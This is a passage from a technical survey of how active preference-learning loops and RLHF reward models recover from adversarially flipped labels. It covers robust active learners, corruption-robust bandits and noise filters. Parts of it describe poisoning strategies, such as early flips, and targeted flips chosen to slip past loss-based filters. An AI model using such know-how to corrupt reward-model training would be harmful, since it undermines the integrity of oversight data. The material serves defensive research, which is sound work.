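| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7 | 25.8 |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97.2 | 64.7 |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 99.9 | 80.0 |

Without a warm start, the filter helped a great deal on Button Press but did little on Walker, where it may have hurt when 10% of labels were flipped. Walker's runs had only 500 or 1,000 labels, compared with 10,000 or 20,000 for Button Press, so early filtering errors had fewer later labels to offset them. This fits Cheng and colleagues' account of accumulated errors. However, the standard deviations on Walker range from 93 to 190, and a warm start improves the reward model and the policy as well as the filter.

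The full method can also learn from very noisy human labels. Five students without robotics training gave 100 labels for a backflip task, and RIME still learned to perform consecutive backflips even though nearly 40% of the labels were wrong.

### Filtering by a second model

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) describe a circular problem in which a reward model has to identify the same noisy labels it has learned from. Their alternative, collaborative reward modelling, trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model picks the labels with the lowest loss, and the other trains on them. Both models move from easy to hard comparisons so that neither falls far behind the other.

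They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in a fixed dataset at random, so the corruption wasn't early or limited to particular comparisons, and there were no active queries. With 40% flipped, an ordinary reward model scored 64.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A single model trained from easy to hard without a filter scored 71.5, a single model that filtered by its own loss scored 67.6, and the two collaborating models scored 74.4. Compared with the unfiltered model trained from easy to hard, self-filtering lowered the score by 2.5 points with no added flips and by 3.9 points at 40%. Self-filtering still beat the ordinary model, so it removed only part of the gain.

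The same experiments show why a filter that works on a fixed dataset can't be relied on in the first rounds of a loop. With 40% of labels flipped, 78% of the ordinary model's highest-loss labels were flips, so high loss was a good indicator of a flipped label. If an adversary flipped 60% of the labels in the first few rounds, and the model had no initial bias towards either ranking, the symmetry between a set of labels and its reversal suggests that about 78% of the high-loss labels would be honest.

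A second model does not solve that problem if both models learn from the same early flips. Zhang and colleagues warn that noisy labels shape both models' early judgments, so the models can pass errors to each other when they exchange selections. To estimate the noise rate, they suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. In an active loop, the same sample could also be used to check whether the filter is removing flipped labels or correct ones, especially if the sample came from the first rounds.

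### Flips that depend on the comparison

Real labelling mistakes are rarely spread evenly. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested errors that depend on the behaviour being compared. Separate versions flipped labels on pairs with similar movements, pairs that differed greatly in the force applied, and pairs for which the reward model predicted a near-tie. The flips affected 10–40% of labels throughout training. The paper lists random selection, disagreement and entropy as options for choosing queries, so it is unclear how actively the loop chose them.

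False labels on near-ties are hard to filter by loss, because a true label and a false one both have a loss of 0.69 when the model predicts 0.5. On HalfCheetah, a running task, with 40% of labels flipped on near-ties, RIME's average return was 2, compared with 188 for PEBBLE without a filter. When the flips also favoured similar movements, RIME's average return was 0.04 and PEBBLE's was 280.

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform a noise-robust one in most settings. But RIME was the only noise-robust method they tested, and they base the claim on how often it was not the best of four algorithms, which was in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME looks better when compared with PEBBLE alone. Across seven kinds of feature-dependent noise at four rates, RIME has the higher average in 10 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 20 on Walker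 and 24 on Quadruped, according to the paper's tables. Each average comes from five runs, often with large spreads.

An adversary who knows how the filter works can choose false labels that are likely to pass it. In another test, labels were flipped on comparisons where the reward model already favoured the false answer, so the false labels had a low loss. With 40% of labels flipped, RIME's return on HalfCheetah was 26, compared with 309 under uniform flips. On Walker, the targeted flips did less harm than uniform flips at every rate, perhaps because labels that agree with the model's existing errors change it less. Such flips reinforce existing errors, whereas an adversary acting in the first rounds has to create them.

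The number of false labels can matter less than which comparisons they affect. On CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, a vision-language model mislabeled 46% of comparisons, yet the controller trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where ranking the wrong one higher does little harm.

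## When the loop recovers after the corruption stops

Once the adversary stops, new labels can be wrong only by chance. Whether they can correct for the early flips depends first on whether the learner has already ruled out the true preferences. Binary search is a simple example with a single unknown.

### Bisection with and without an allowance for error

Suppose a learner is looking for a threshold between 0 and 1, with minus labels below it and plus labels above it. If the learner fully trusts every answer, one flipped label permanently excludes the true threshold, as in the earlier binary search.

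A more cautious learner assumes that each answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. It spreads its belief over all positions as a probability density and queries the median, so half of the probability lies on each side. Either answer then has probability 1/2, and Bayes' rule multiplies the density on the side the answer favours by $2(1-\varepsilon)$ and the density on the other side by $2\varepsilon$. After $k$ flips and $m$ correct answers, the density at the true threshold has changed by the factor

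$$(2\varepsilon)^k\,\big(2(1-\varepsilon)\big)^m$$

Setting this to 1 gives the number of correct answers that return the density to its starting level:

$$m = k\,\frac{\ln\big(1/(2\varepsilon)\big)}{\ln\big(2(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

This is 2.7 correct answers per flip for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 5.7 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For $\varepsilon = 0$, the density at the truth is zero after one flip, and no number of answers restores it. Offsetting a flip takes more than one correct answer because a correct answer can at most double the density at the truth, whereas a flip can divide it by any amount.

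The trace below uses a true threshold of 0.3 and a flip on the first question. All later answers are correct.

| Question | Point queried, ε = 0 | Point queried, ε = 0.1 | Answer | Density at the truth, ε = 0.1 | Probability that the threshold is below 0.5, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | minus (flipped) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.722 | plus | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.599 | plus | 0.65 | 0.32 |
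| 4 | 0.563 | 0.530 | plus | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.429 | plus | 2.10 | 0.92 |

Both learners receive the same answers. The trusting learner approaches 0.5 from above, while the cautious learner returns to the correct half on its fifth question, or on its eighth if $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The allowance adds few questions when nobody tampers with the answers. Raising the density at the truth a millionfold takes 20 correct answers for $\varepsilon = 0$ and 23.5 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each flip adds 3.7 questions to the total, counting the flip itself and the 2.7 correct answers that offset it. Once the flips stop, the learner stays a fixed number of questions behind an uncorrupted run.

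The calculation assumes that the learner can query the exact median, that one error rate applies to every question, and that all answers after the flips are correct. The last two assumptions do not hold for honest preference labels. If honest annotators err 10% of the time and the learner assumes this rate, offsetting a flip takes 4.4 answers on average instead of 2.7. If they err more often than the learner assumes, the true threshold can lose density even without an adversary. This happens when the real error rate exceeds 14.9% for a learner that assumes $\varepsilon = 0.01$, or 26.8% for one that assumes $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On a pair with a true score difference of 1, 26.9% of honest annotators choose the lower-scored answer, which is just above the second limit. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this mismatch by predicting more disagreement on closer pairs.

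Querying the median is equivalent to smallest-margin selection, because the learner's averaged prediction at the median is 0.5. Smallest-margin selection got stuck after three flips on pair 1 because its later labels were about a different weight. In bisection, however, the true threshold is the only unknown, so every answer is evidence about it.

### Hard elimination and the timing of corruption

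Chen and colleagues extend the comparison to any finite set of classification rules (hypotheses). Their benchmark is a passive learner, which gets labels for all $n$ examples and picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors. Let $R^*$ be the error rate of the best hypothesis on honest labels. If the total corruption $C$ is at most $n/8$, the passive learner's error exceeds $R^*$ by at most a chosen target $a$ plus a term of order $R^*C/n$. For example, if $R^*$ is 5% and 1,000 of 100,000 rounds are corrupted, that term is, ignoring constants, about 0.05 percentage points.

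The damage is small because the adversary chooses its plan before the examples are drawn. It cannot target the specific examples drawn, so on average at most an eighth of the labels on any kind of example are false. When the false labels occur makes no difference, because the passive learner gives every label equal weight.

RobustCAL, a close relative of the DHM algorithm, requests a label only if its remaining hypotheses disagree on the example. At checkpoints spaced at growing intervals, it permanently discards every hypothesis $h$ for which

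$$\hat L_t(h) - \hat L_t(\hat h) > \sqrt{\frac{2b\hat\rho}{t}} + \frac{3b}{2t} + \frac{\hat\rho}{2}$$

Here $\hat L_t$ is the error rate measured so far, $\hat h$ is the hypothesis with the lowest measured error, $\hat\rho$ is the share of examples on which $h$ and $\hat h$ differ, and $b$ grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Chen and colleagues added the last term. Corruption can shift the measured difference between two hypotheses by at most $2\hat\rho C/t$, which is $\hat\rho/4$ when $C = t/8$, so the added term covers it. Chen and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the original rule eliminates the best hypothesis at this level of corruption.

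If the corruption so far is at most $t/8$ at every checkpoint, the modified algorithm is about as accurate as the passive learner. The algorithm needs only $R^*n + \log n$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. This assumes a bounded disagreement coefficient, which measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining hypotheses approach the best one. An adversary that flips every label with probability 1/8 throughout the run satisfies the corruption condition.

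An adversary that flips every label at the start and then stops can prevent full recovery, even if it corrupts few labels in total. Chen and colleagues point out that it can make RobustCAL delete the best hypothesis. Uncorrupted labels collected later can then lead only to the best hypothesis that remains.

The rule does tolerate a few early flips, however. With 1,000 hypotheses, a permitted failure rate of 5% and checkpoints at powers of two, for example, the allowance is so large at first that nothing can be eliminated before example 512. If the best hypothesis is perfect and the set also contains its exact opposite, the adversary has to flip about 470 of the first 512 labels to have the best hypothesis discarded at that checkpoint. More generally, the term $\hat\rho/2$ keeps a perfect hypothesis from being eliminated unless more than three quarters of the labels on which it differs from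 its rival are false. Still, 470 flips are less than 0.5% of a run of 100,000 examples, and they would do almost no harm if spread over the run.

### Soft elimination

Chen and colleagues instead propose CALruption, an algorithm that never discards a hypothesis. It estimates how much worse each hypothesis is than the best one and tests the poor ones less often. They adapted this method, known as soft elimination, from the bandit algorithm BARBAR.

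The run consists of epochs, each four times as long as the one before. In epoch $m$, an example on which two hypotheses disagree gets a label with probability at least

$$\hat\rho\; 4^{\,j-m}$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the share of examples on which the two differ and $2^{-j}$ is the estimated gap of the worse one, rounded up to a power of one half. Suppose flips make the best hypothesis look 20 percentage points worse than a rival that differs from it on 20% of examples. The gap rounds up to 1/4, so $j = 2$, and in epoch 5 each such example has at least a 1 in 320 chance of getting a label. If the estimate stayed as bad, the chance would fall to a quarter in the next epoch, but that epoch has four times as many examples. The true hypothesis would therefore get about the same number of test labels in every epoch.

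CALruption also limits how long a false label can affect its estimates. In each epoch, it re-estimates the gaps from that epoch's labels and gives the previous estimate a weight of only 5/32. It also uses importance weighting, with a robust average that keeps a few heavily weighted labels from dominating. In the proof, the error that early corruption causes in the estimated gaps falls to a quarter of its previous size with each uncorrupted epoch.

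The final error exceeds $R^*$ by at most

$$a + 24\,\frac{\bar C}{n}$$

where $\bar C$ counts an epoch's corruption in full if it exceeds 1/32 of that epoch's length, and multiplies it by $R^*$ otherwise. The label cost, again apart from logarithmic factors and with a bounded disagreement coefficient, is about $(R^*)^2 n + \log n + C$. Each unit of corruption thus costs roughly one extra label, up to logarithms.

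This bound is weaker than the passive one when the adversary concentrates its flips. Chen and colleagues argue that $\bar C$ is usually close to $R^*C$, because a fully corrupted early epoch contributes little to the total. But if all the corruption falls in the first epoch and exceeds 1/32 of its length, $\bar C$ equals $C$. With 200,000 flips in a first epoch of 800,000 examples, and 1.5 billion examples in all, the second term is about 0.3 percentage points, and it still goes to zero as honest examples accumulate.

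The guarantee is a proof of principle. For 1,000 hypotheses and a target of $a = 0.1$, the algorithm needs about 1.5 billion unlabelled examples with the theorem's constants. It labels every example in its first epoch, which would contain more than 800,000, so a preference dataset of 20,000 labels would run out long before the query probabilities first changed. The constants come from a worst-case analysis, and a practical version could use much smaller ones, but the theorem would then no longer apply.

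### An adversary that reacts to the queries

Chen and colleagues assume an adversary that fixes its plan in advance, and they leave adaptive adversaries to future work. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* gives an active learner for the harder, adaptive case. The learner goes through a pool of $m$ examples, of which the adversary may corrupt a share $\eta$. It queries an example if the remaining hypotheses disagree on it, and discards a hypothesis only when that hypothesis disagrees with more than $\eta m$ of the queried labels.

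This is hard elimination, but early flips can't make it fail while the adversary stays within its budget, because the learner allows for the whole budget from the first query. If some hypothesis fits all the uncorrupted labels, it disagrees with at most $\eta m$ labels in total, whenever the flips occur, so the learner never eliminates it. RobustCAL's tolerance instead starts small and grows with the number of examples seen, so a burst of flips at the start can exceed it.

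With a pool of 10,000 evenly spaced points, a true threshold at 0.3 and an $\eta$ of 1%, every threshold that remains at the end differs from the true one on at most 2% of the points, even if the first 100 answers are all false. The learner's predictions are therefore certain below 0.28 and above 0.32, but not in between.

The method requires a value for $\eta$, and this guarantee also requires a perfect hypothesis. If the adversary can make 101 flips when the learner expects at most 100, it can make the learner permanently discard the correct hypothesis. With preference labels, a count of mistakes would also have to allow for disagreement among honest annotators.

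### From bandits to preferences

The same problem arises in bandit learning, where a learner chooses among options of unknown quality. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud. A bot repeatedly triggers an advertisement without clicking on it, which makes the advertisement look unpopular, so the platform shows a competitor's instead.

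A common algorithm tries all options in turn and drops one when its confidence interval falls wholly below another's. Suppose there are two options, $T = 100{,}000$ rounds, and an interval half-width of $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ after $n$ trials of an option. If the adversary makes the better option always fail and the other always succeed, the algorithm drops the better one after 47 trials of each. That takes 94 corrupted rounds, less than 0.1% of the run, and the algorithm never tries the better option again.

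When the corruption budget is known, the learner can widen its confidence intervals to account for it. When the budget is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm in parallel. The fast copies settle early but tolerate little corruption, while the slow copies each run in a small, random share of the rounds. A copy that runs in one round in 64 encounters, on average, fewer than two of 100 corrupted rounds, even if all 100 come at the start. When a slow copy eliminates an option, the faster copies must drop it too. This works because the adversary knows the learner's probabilities but not which option it will draw.

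Dueling bandits bring the problem closer to preference learning, because the learner sees only which of two options wins. Performance is measured by regret, the total shortfall in true score of the chosen options compared with the best ones available. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let the adversary see both the chosen pair and the honest answer before it decides whether to flip the label. Their algorithm, RCDB, fits a logistic model in which label $i$ has weight

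$$w_i = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{z_i^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} z_i}}\right\}, \qquad \Sigma_i = \lambda I + \kappa\sum_{s<i} w_s z_s z_s^\top$$

Here $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed score differences, which is the reciprocal of Wu and Sun's constant. The square root is large when earlier queries have hardly covered the pair's direction. The first labels in any direction therefore get the smallest weights and keep them for the rest of the run.

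On pair 1, the first three labels get weights of 0.51, 0.57 and 0.62, and the weight reaches 1 at the eleventh label. These figures assume one feature, weights limited to between −1 and 1, $\lambda = 1$ and an expected budget of three flips. If the first three labels are flips and the next three are votes for A, the votes for A outweigh the flips by 2.18 to 1.70, so A ranks first. Equal weights would give a tie. The advantage is modest because weights rise slowly. With an expected budget of 30 flips, the first label gets a weight of 0.05, and the weight takes about 1,700 labels on the pair to reach 1.

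The weights depend only on which pairs the learner chose, so a vote for A doesn't lose weight for contradicting the model, as it wrongly did under the label filters in the last section. However, the weights reduce the influence of honest first labels as much as false ones, and they also counteract importance weighting.

The cap prevents any single flip from shifting the estimate by more than about $\alpha$, measured relative to the model's uncertainty. Di and colleagues set $\alpha$ in inverse proportion to $C$, so that $C$ flips together add no more error than ordinary sampling noise would. The resulting regret is of order $(d\sqrt T + dC)/\kappa$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ the number of rounds. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee lower regret for every curve that turns score differences into probabilities and has slope at least $\kappa$.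 For the logistic curve, a second version of their algorithm removes $\kappa$ from the term that grows with $\sqrt T$, but the corruption term is still proportional to $C/\kappa$. A fixed number of early flips therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound, and the average regret per round still goes to zero.

This again requires guessing how many labels the adversary will flip. If the learner prepares for $\sqrt T$ flips (100 in 10,000 rounds), its regret without corruption keeps the same order. If the adversary exceeds the guess, the guarantee no longer holds, and regret may grow in proportion to $T$. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, against an adversary that sees the learner's choice, no algorithm can be nearly optimal on clean data and also keep regret below linear growth once the flips reach the order of $\sqrt T$.

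### Corruption that fades and honest answers that arrive late

Early corruption can fade gradually. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) study people who gradually learn what they like. At round $t$, an error shifts the difference between two options' scores by at most a constant times $t^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 0.5$ and a constant of 1, this limit is 1 in the first round, 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000. If the true difference between two options is 1, a shift of 0.1 lowers the chance that the better one wins from 73% to 71%.

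The decay alone does not help much. In the worst case, regret is still at least of order $d\max\{\sqrt T, T^\rho\}$, even if the learner knows $\rho$. Earlier work on arbitrary corruption with the same total found lower bounds of the same order, but the settings differ enough that Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint that the two problems are equally hard. These bounds depend on the total corruption, which does not grow with $T$ if a burst ends after a fixed number of rounds. The burst's effect on regret should therefore eventually become small compared with the $\sqrt T$ regret that learning incurs anyway. However, flipping a label with certainty is a harsher change than shifting scores by a limited amount, so the upper bound from Cheng and colleagues does not cover it directly.

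Their algorithm, RoSMID, compares its current option with a random neighbour and moves towards the winner. It never eliminates an option, and it takes smaller steps when $\rho$ is large, so early errors push it less far. The theory assumes that the true score has a single peak and falls more steeply the further an option is from it. Uncorrupted comparisons therefore point towards higher scores from wherever the flipped labels have pushed the learner, and it can recover without returning to the mislabelled pairs. Few reward models for text could rely on this assumption.

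In simulations with five-dimensional options and 100,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the theory predicts. When the learner does not know $\rho$, taking smaller steps lets it tolerate more corruption, but Cheng and colleagues prove that smaller steps also raise regret on some problems with no corruption.

Delays make recovery harder because honest answers may be slow to arrive. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) combines delayed and flipped answers. While most answers are still pending, the learner has few labels, so each flipped label has more influence on the estimate. Before each choice, the learner must also predict features it will see only afterward, such as the temperature of a delivered meal.

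Oh's algorithm uses weights like those of RCDB, but it fixes each weight when the learner chooses the pair and counts pairs whose labels have not yet arrived. The adversary therefore cannot change a label's weight by delaying the label. If it could, the effects of delay and corruption could multiply in the regret bound. With fixed weights, the effects add instead, and the bound is of order $d(\sqrt T + C + D)$ if the learner can predict the late features quickly enough. $D$ is the average delay when delays are random and the square root of the total delay when an adversary sets them.

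The experiments come unusually close to testing early flips. The adversary had 25 flips. False answers arrived immediately, while random delays held back honest ones for about 100 rounds, so a flip in the opening rounds would have reached the learner long before any honest answer. Over ten runs, the new algorithm had lower regret than RCDB in every delay setting without late features. Oh did not report how accurately the fitted model ranked pairs that the learner had stopped choosing.

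### Low regret and an accurate reward model

A learner can have low regret and still end with a poor reward model, because regret depends only on the options it chooses. Suppose a prompt has three answers, P, Q and R, with true scores of 2, 0 and −1. Once the learner always chooses P, it adds no further regret, even if early flipped labels have left the model ranking Q below R. Comparing P with itself cannot correct that order.

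The guarantee for RCDB allows this outcome. Its error bound for the score difference of a pair is

$$|z^\top(\hat\theta - \theta^*)| \le \beta\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true weights. The right-hand side is also the bonus the algorithm adds when it selects pairs, and it picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated scores plus bonus. If the estimates are close to the true scores, choosing P twice gives a sum of 4 and no bonus. P and Q together have a sum of 2, so the algorithm stops comparing them once their bonus falls below 2. It stops comparing P with R once that bonus falls below 3, and Q with R once it falls below 5. The bound then permits errors of up to 2 in the difference between P and Q, and up to 3 in that between P and R. The true difference between Q and R is only 1, so their order can stay wrong indefinitely.

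This error is harmless for a recommender system that only has to show P. But a reward model in RLHF has to score whatever the next policy writes, so a prompt for which the policy produces only answers like Q and R would expose the mistake. Conversely, a learner that compares random pairs accumulates regret in every round because it keeps choosing bad options, but it collects evidence about all the options. The regret bounds for dueling bandits therefore show that a learner can return to choosing good answers after early flips, but not that its reward model regains the accuracy it would have had without them.

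### Three conditions for recovery

The reward model itself recovers only if the true ranking keeps some weight, the loop keeps selecting queries that bear on the corrupted comparison, and the uncorrupted labels outweigh the corrupted ones before the labelling budget runs out.

A logistic reward model with a normal prior gives every set of weights some probability, however many flipped labels it is trained on, so by default it meets the condition that the correct hypothesis keep some probability. Other parts of the system can still break that condition. For example, a filter that discards every vote for A has the same effect as eliminating the hypothesis that A is better. A warm start helps only if it leaves the model close enough to the truth for the filter to accept votes for A.

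Once a model has more than one weight, the learner needs a separate safeguard to keep it asking questions. CALruption sets minimum query probabilities. RCDB uses a bonus, but only for pairs that might contain a good option. Smallest-margin selection has no such safeguard. The questions don't have to repeat the corrupted pair, as long as together they determine the weights that the flipped labels distorted.

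The evidence and the budget can be put into one formula for a single pair. Suppose the first $k$ labels favour the worse answer, a share $s$ of later queries goes to comparisons like that pair, and honest annotators choose the better answer with probability $p$. Each honest label then moves the vote count by $2p-1$ on average, and the count has to rise from $-k$ to $+1$. The average number of later labels until the better answer ranks first is

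$$N = \frac{k+1}{s\,(2p-1)}$$

For three flips, a true score difference of 1 and a share of 0.5%, the formula gives the 1,730 labels found earlier for random exploration. At that share, a loop with 20,000 labels could on average reverse about 45 flips. For a closer pair, with a true difference of 0.2, reversing three flips would take about 8,000 labels, although a wrong ranking there does less harm. The formula gives only the number of labels needed to restore the correct order. After that, the estimated difference is still too small until honest labels outnumber the false ones many times over.

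In this formula, a few flips can take more labels to reverse than many flips if they lower $s$ further. For the pair with a true difference of 1, thirty flips that leave $s$ at 0.5% take about 13,400 labels to reverse, while three flips that cut $s$ to 0.05% take about 17,300.

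## What experiments on noisy labels and active selection show

Researchers often warn that active selection increases the harm done by bad labels. In *Reliable Active Learning from Unreliable Labels via Neural Collapse Geometry*, Goel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write that the usual acquisition rules often amplify label errors because they keep selecting mislabelled or redundant examples. They also claim in the abstract that their method is robust to synthetic label noise, but they show no experiment with noisy labels in their tables or figures.

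Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested two common explanations for why the warning might be right. The first is that uncertain examples may be harder to label, so a learner that seeks them out collects more false labels. The second is that a false label near the decision boundary may do more harm than one elsewhere.

### Uy's test on three datasets

Uy used three public classification datasets of 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope events. Each run started with 20 correct labels and added five more at a time until there were 120. Uy trained a logistic regression on examples chosen either by smallest margin or at random, and repeated each comparison on 100 random splits of the data. Within a split, both selection rules had the same starting labels, and any example mislabelled for one was also mislabelled for the other.

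Uniform noise flipped every label after the first 20 with the same probability $\rho$, which ranged up to 30%. Difficulty-dependent noise had the same average rate across the pool but flipped harder examples more often, with probability

$$q_i = \rho + \gamma_\rho\,(d_i - \bar d)$$

where $d_i$ is the difficulty of example $i$, $\bar d$ is the average difficulty, and the slope $\gamma_\rho$ keeps every probability below 0.45. Difficulty came from a separate random-forest model trained on correct labels, and was highest where that model's prediction was closest to 0.5. The noise therefore did not depend on the learner's own predictions.

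With correct labels, smallest margin raised balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) by 1.77 percentage points on tumours, 1.45 on banknotes and 1.09 on telescope events, averaged over the run. Noise reduced this advantage in some conditions, but the average advantage stayed positive on all three datasets for both kinds of noise at every rate.

On the tumour data, difficulty-dependent noise cut the advantage by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than uniform noise did at all six noise rates from 2.5% to 20%. The other two datasets showed no such reliable difference. An average over the run can also obscure a late loss. With 30% difficulty-dependent noise on the tumour data, smallest margin was ahead at 13 of the 20 checkpoints after the start but finished 0.24 points behind, although a gap that small could easily be chance.

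To test whether false labels near the boundary do more harm, Uy reran the smallest-margin learner with uniform noise, at a rate that gave it about as many false labels as it had collected under difficulty-dependent noise. The difficulty-dependent errors were not reliably more harmful on any dataset. On the telescope data they did less harm than uniform errors, by 1.38 points at an average noise rate of 10% and 1.89 points at 15%. The experiment can't show why, but a flipped label on an easy example may shift a logistic model more than one near a tie.

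The result also depends on the measure. With correct labels on the telescope data, smallest-margin selection finished 1.12 points ahead in balanced accuracy but 2.21 points behind in average precision, which measures how well the model ranks examples. A reward model could similarly do better on one measure and worse on another, because policy training uses the size of its scores as well as which answer scores higher.

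Uy's experiment did not test early corruption, because the first 20 labels, the seed set, were always correct. At a 10% noise rate, about ten of the next 100 labels are flipped. An adversary who flipped ten seed labels instead would corrupt half the seed set. This would distort the early queries, which bring most of the benefit of active selection. In a longer run on correct tumour labels, the advantage of smallest-margin selection peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.27 points with 400.

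The noise continued until the end of each run, so the experiments did not test recovery either. Uy is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint. It covers classification with at most 30 features. Uy set the hypotheses before looking at the results but did not register them publicly.

### Labellers who err where the model is unsure

Entropy sampling did worse in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, where errors depend on the learner's own uncertainty. Each simulated labeller has an accuracy $a$ between 0.5 and 0.95, and each example has an entropy $e$ under the current model. In the milder of two noise models, a label is false whenever

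$$e\,(1-a) \ge 0.2$$

With two classes, $e$ is at most 0.69, so a labeller with accuracy above 0.71 never errs. A labeller with accuracy 0.5 errs on every example where the model's prediction is between about 0.14 and 0.86.

The table gives F1 scores after ten rounds in which random labellers answered the queries. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Each score is an average over 50 or 100 runs.

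| Dataset | Random, milder noise | Entropy, milder noise | Random, severe noise | Entropy, severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.230 | 0.205 |
| Ionosphere | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
| Sonar | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Spam | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.230 | 0.143 |
| Forest cover | 0.396 | 0.388 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

According to the paper's text, random selection performed best on every dataset, but the paper's figures show entropy sampling slightly ahead on Ionosphere and, under severe noise, on forest cover.

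Under the severe noise model with two classes, a labeller with an accuracy below about 0.875 always mislabels near-ties, and on average about five in six labellers fall below that threshold. The scores of about 0.1 on Ionosphere are far worse than guessing, so the classifier had probably learned many of the labels in reverse. Uy kept every flip probability below 0.45, so even the hardest examples were more likely to get the true label than the false one. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, because seeking out uncertain examples is much riskier when most of their labels are wrong.

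Entropy sampling beat random selection in tests with less artificial labellers. On music clips that 44 crowd workers had sorted by genre, entropy sampling scored 0.671 and random selection 0.650. The workers had given fewer than a tenth of the possible answers, so a noise model fitted to their behaviour supplied most of the rest. Sending the most uncertain clips to the most accurate workers raised entropy sampling's score to 0.690. On car warranty claims from Ford, again with simulated errors, entropy sampling scored 0.097 and random selection 0.094.

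The paper's method, which chooses examples and labellers together, did best in most of the simulations. But it rejected any label with a noise score above 0.2, the same threshold above which labels were made false, so it could avoid almost every error. In all these tests, errors could occur in every round, so the learner never had a period of guaranteed correct labels in which to recover.

### Acquisition rules on human preferences

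Zhao and Jun compared their greedy rule with five others on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which contains human preferences between pairs of answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained a linear reward model on its features, adding 50 labels per round. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule consistently predicted held-out preferences better than random selection and the other rules. The smallest-margin rule improved slowly at first but eventually came close to the greedy rule. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Zhao and Jun attribute this to the rule ignoring the labels, although the formula they give for it uses the fitted weights, which depend on the labels.

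The dataset has one recorded label per pair, and Zhao and Jun did not add or remove errors, so any false labels were spread through the data that every rule drew on in every round. Smallest margin's recovery from a slow start shows that a learner can make up for poor early queries, but the experiment can't show whether it would also make up for false early labels. The held-out pairs come from the same dataset, so a reward model that learned the annotators' consistent mistakes would be scored as correct for repeating them.

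The smallest-margin rule did not catch up with the other rules in a simulation with 100 pairs and no adversary. Forty pairs were close to ties and differed from one another along essentially one direction in feature space. The other 60 had clear winners and pointed in many directions. Smallest margin mostly selected the near-ties and rarely tested the remaining directions, so after 20,000 labels it had far fewer pairs whose order could be estimated with confidence than any other rule. Selecting near-ties is also what kept the loop on pair 2 in the earlier five-round example.

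### Preference loops with imperfect labellers

*B-Pref* (2021), an early benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, offers query selection by random sampling, entropy, ensemble disagreement and versions that spread queries more widely. One of its simulated teachers, as described in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), reverses its answers to a random 10% of the queried pairs, and another leaves 10% out of the dataset. Running the same loop with both teachers would compare the effects of false labels with those of missing ones. The 2024 paper uses ensemble disagreement because it had reliably produced the best policies in the benchmark. But the error-prone teacher makes mistakes throughout training, as in the main RIME experiments, so this ranking doesn't show which selection rule works best when errors are confined to the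 first rounds.

Disagreement sampling looks less reliable with human labels. When *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* replaced its error-free simulated labels with crowd workers' preferences, active selection did not beat random selection for any method. None of the methods predicted the preferences well, so the labels may have been too inconsistent for any selection rule to help much. The experiment did not vary the workers' error rate or improve their answers later in the run.

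Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, varied the quality of the labeller. They trained language models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, using judges that ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5. For active selection, they used the rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which favours pairs with a large predicted gap. Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection with weak or strong judges, and each round took about twenty times as long.

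Labels from a weak judge resemble early corruption more than random noise does, because the judge can repeat the same kind of mistake from the first label on. When DeBERTa provided the labels, some models won over 90% of comparisons against their starting versions while their scores on general benchmarks fell by more than ten points. DeBERTa also judged those comparisons, so the win rate could not reveal its mistakes.

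In one case, active selection seems to have limited the damage. When Gemma-2B learned from DeBERTa's labels on harmlessness, random selection lowered its benchmark scores by 12.35 points on average, compared with 0.39 points for active selection. Results varied widely between the random-selection runs, some of which collapsed while others did not. The difference between the two selection rules was much smaller for two stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Oh and colleagues used the same judge throughout each run, so they could not measure recovery. Switching from DeBERTa to GPT-5 after a few rounds would make their set-up a test of early errors.

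### Mixing in other queries

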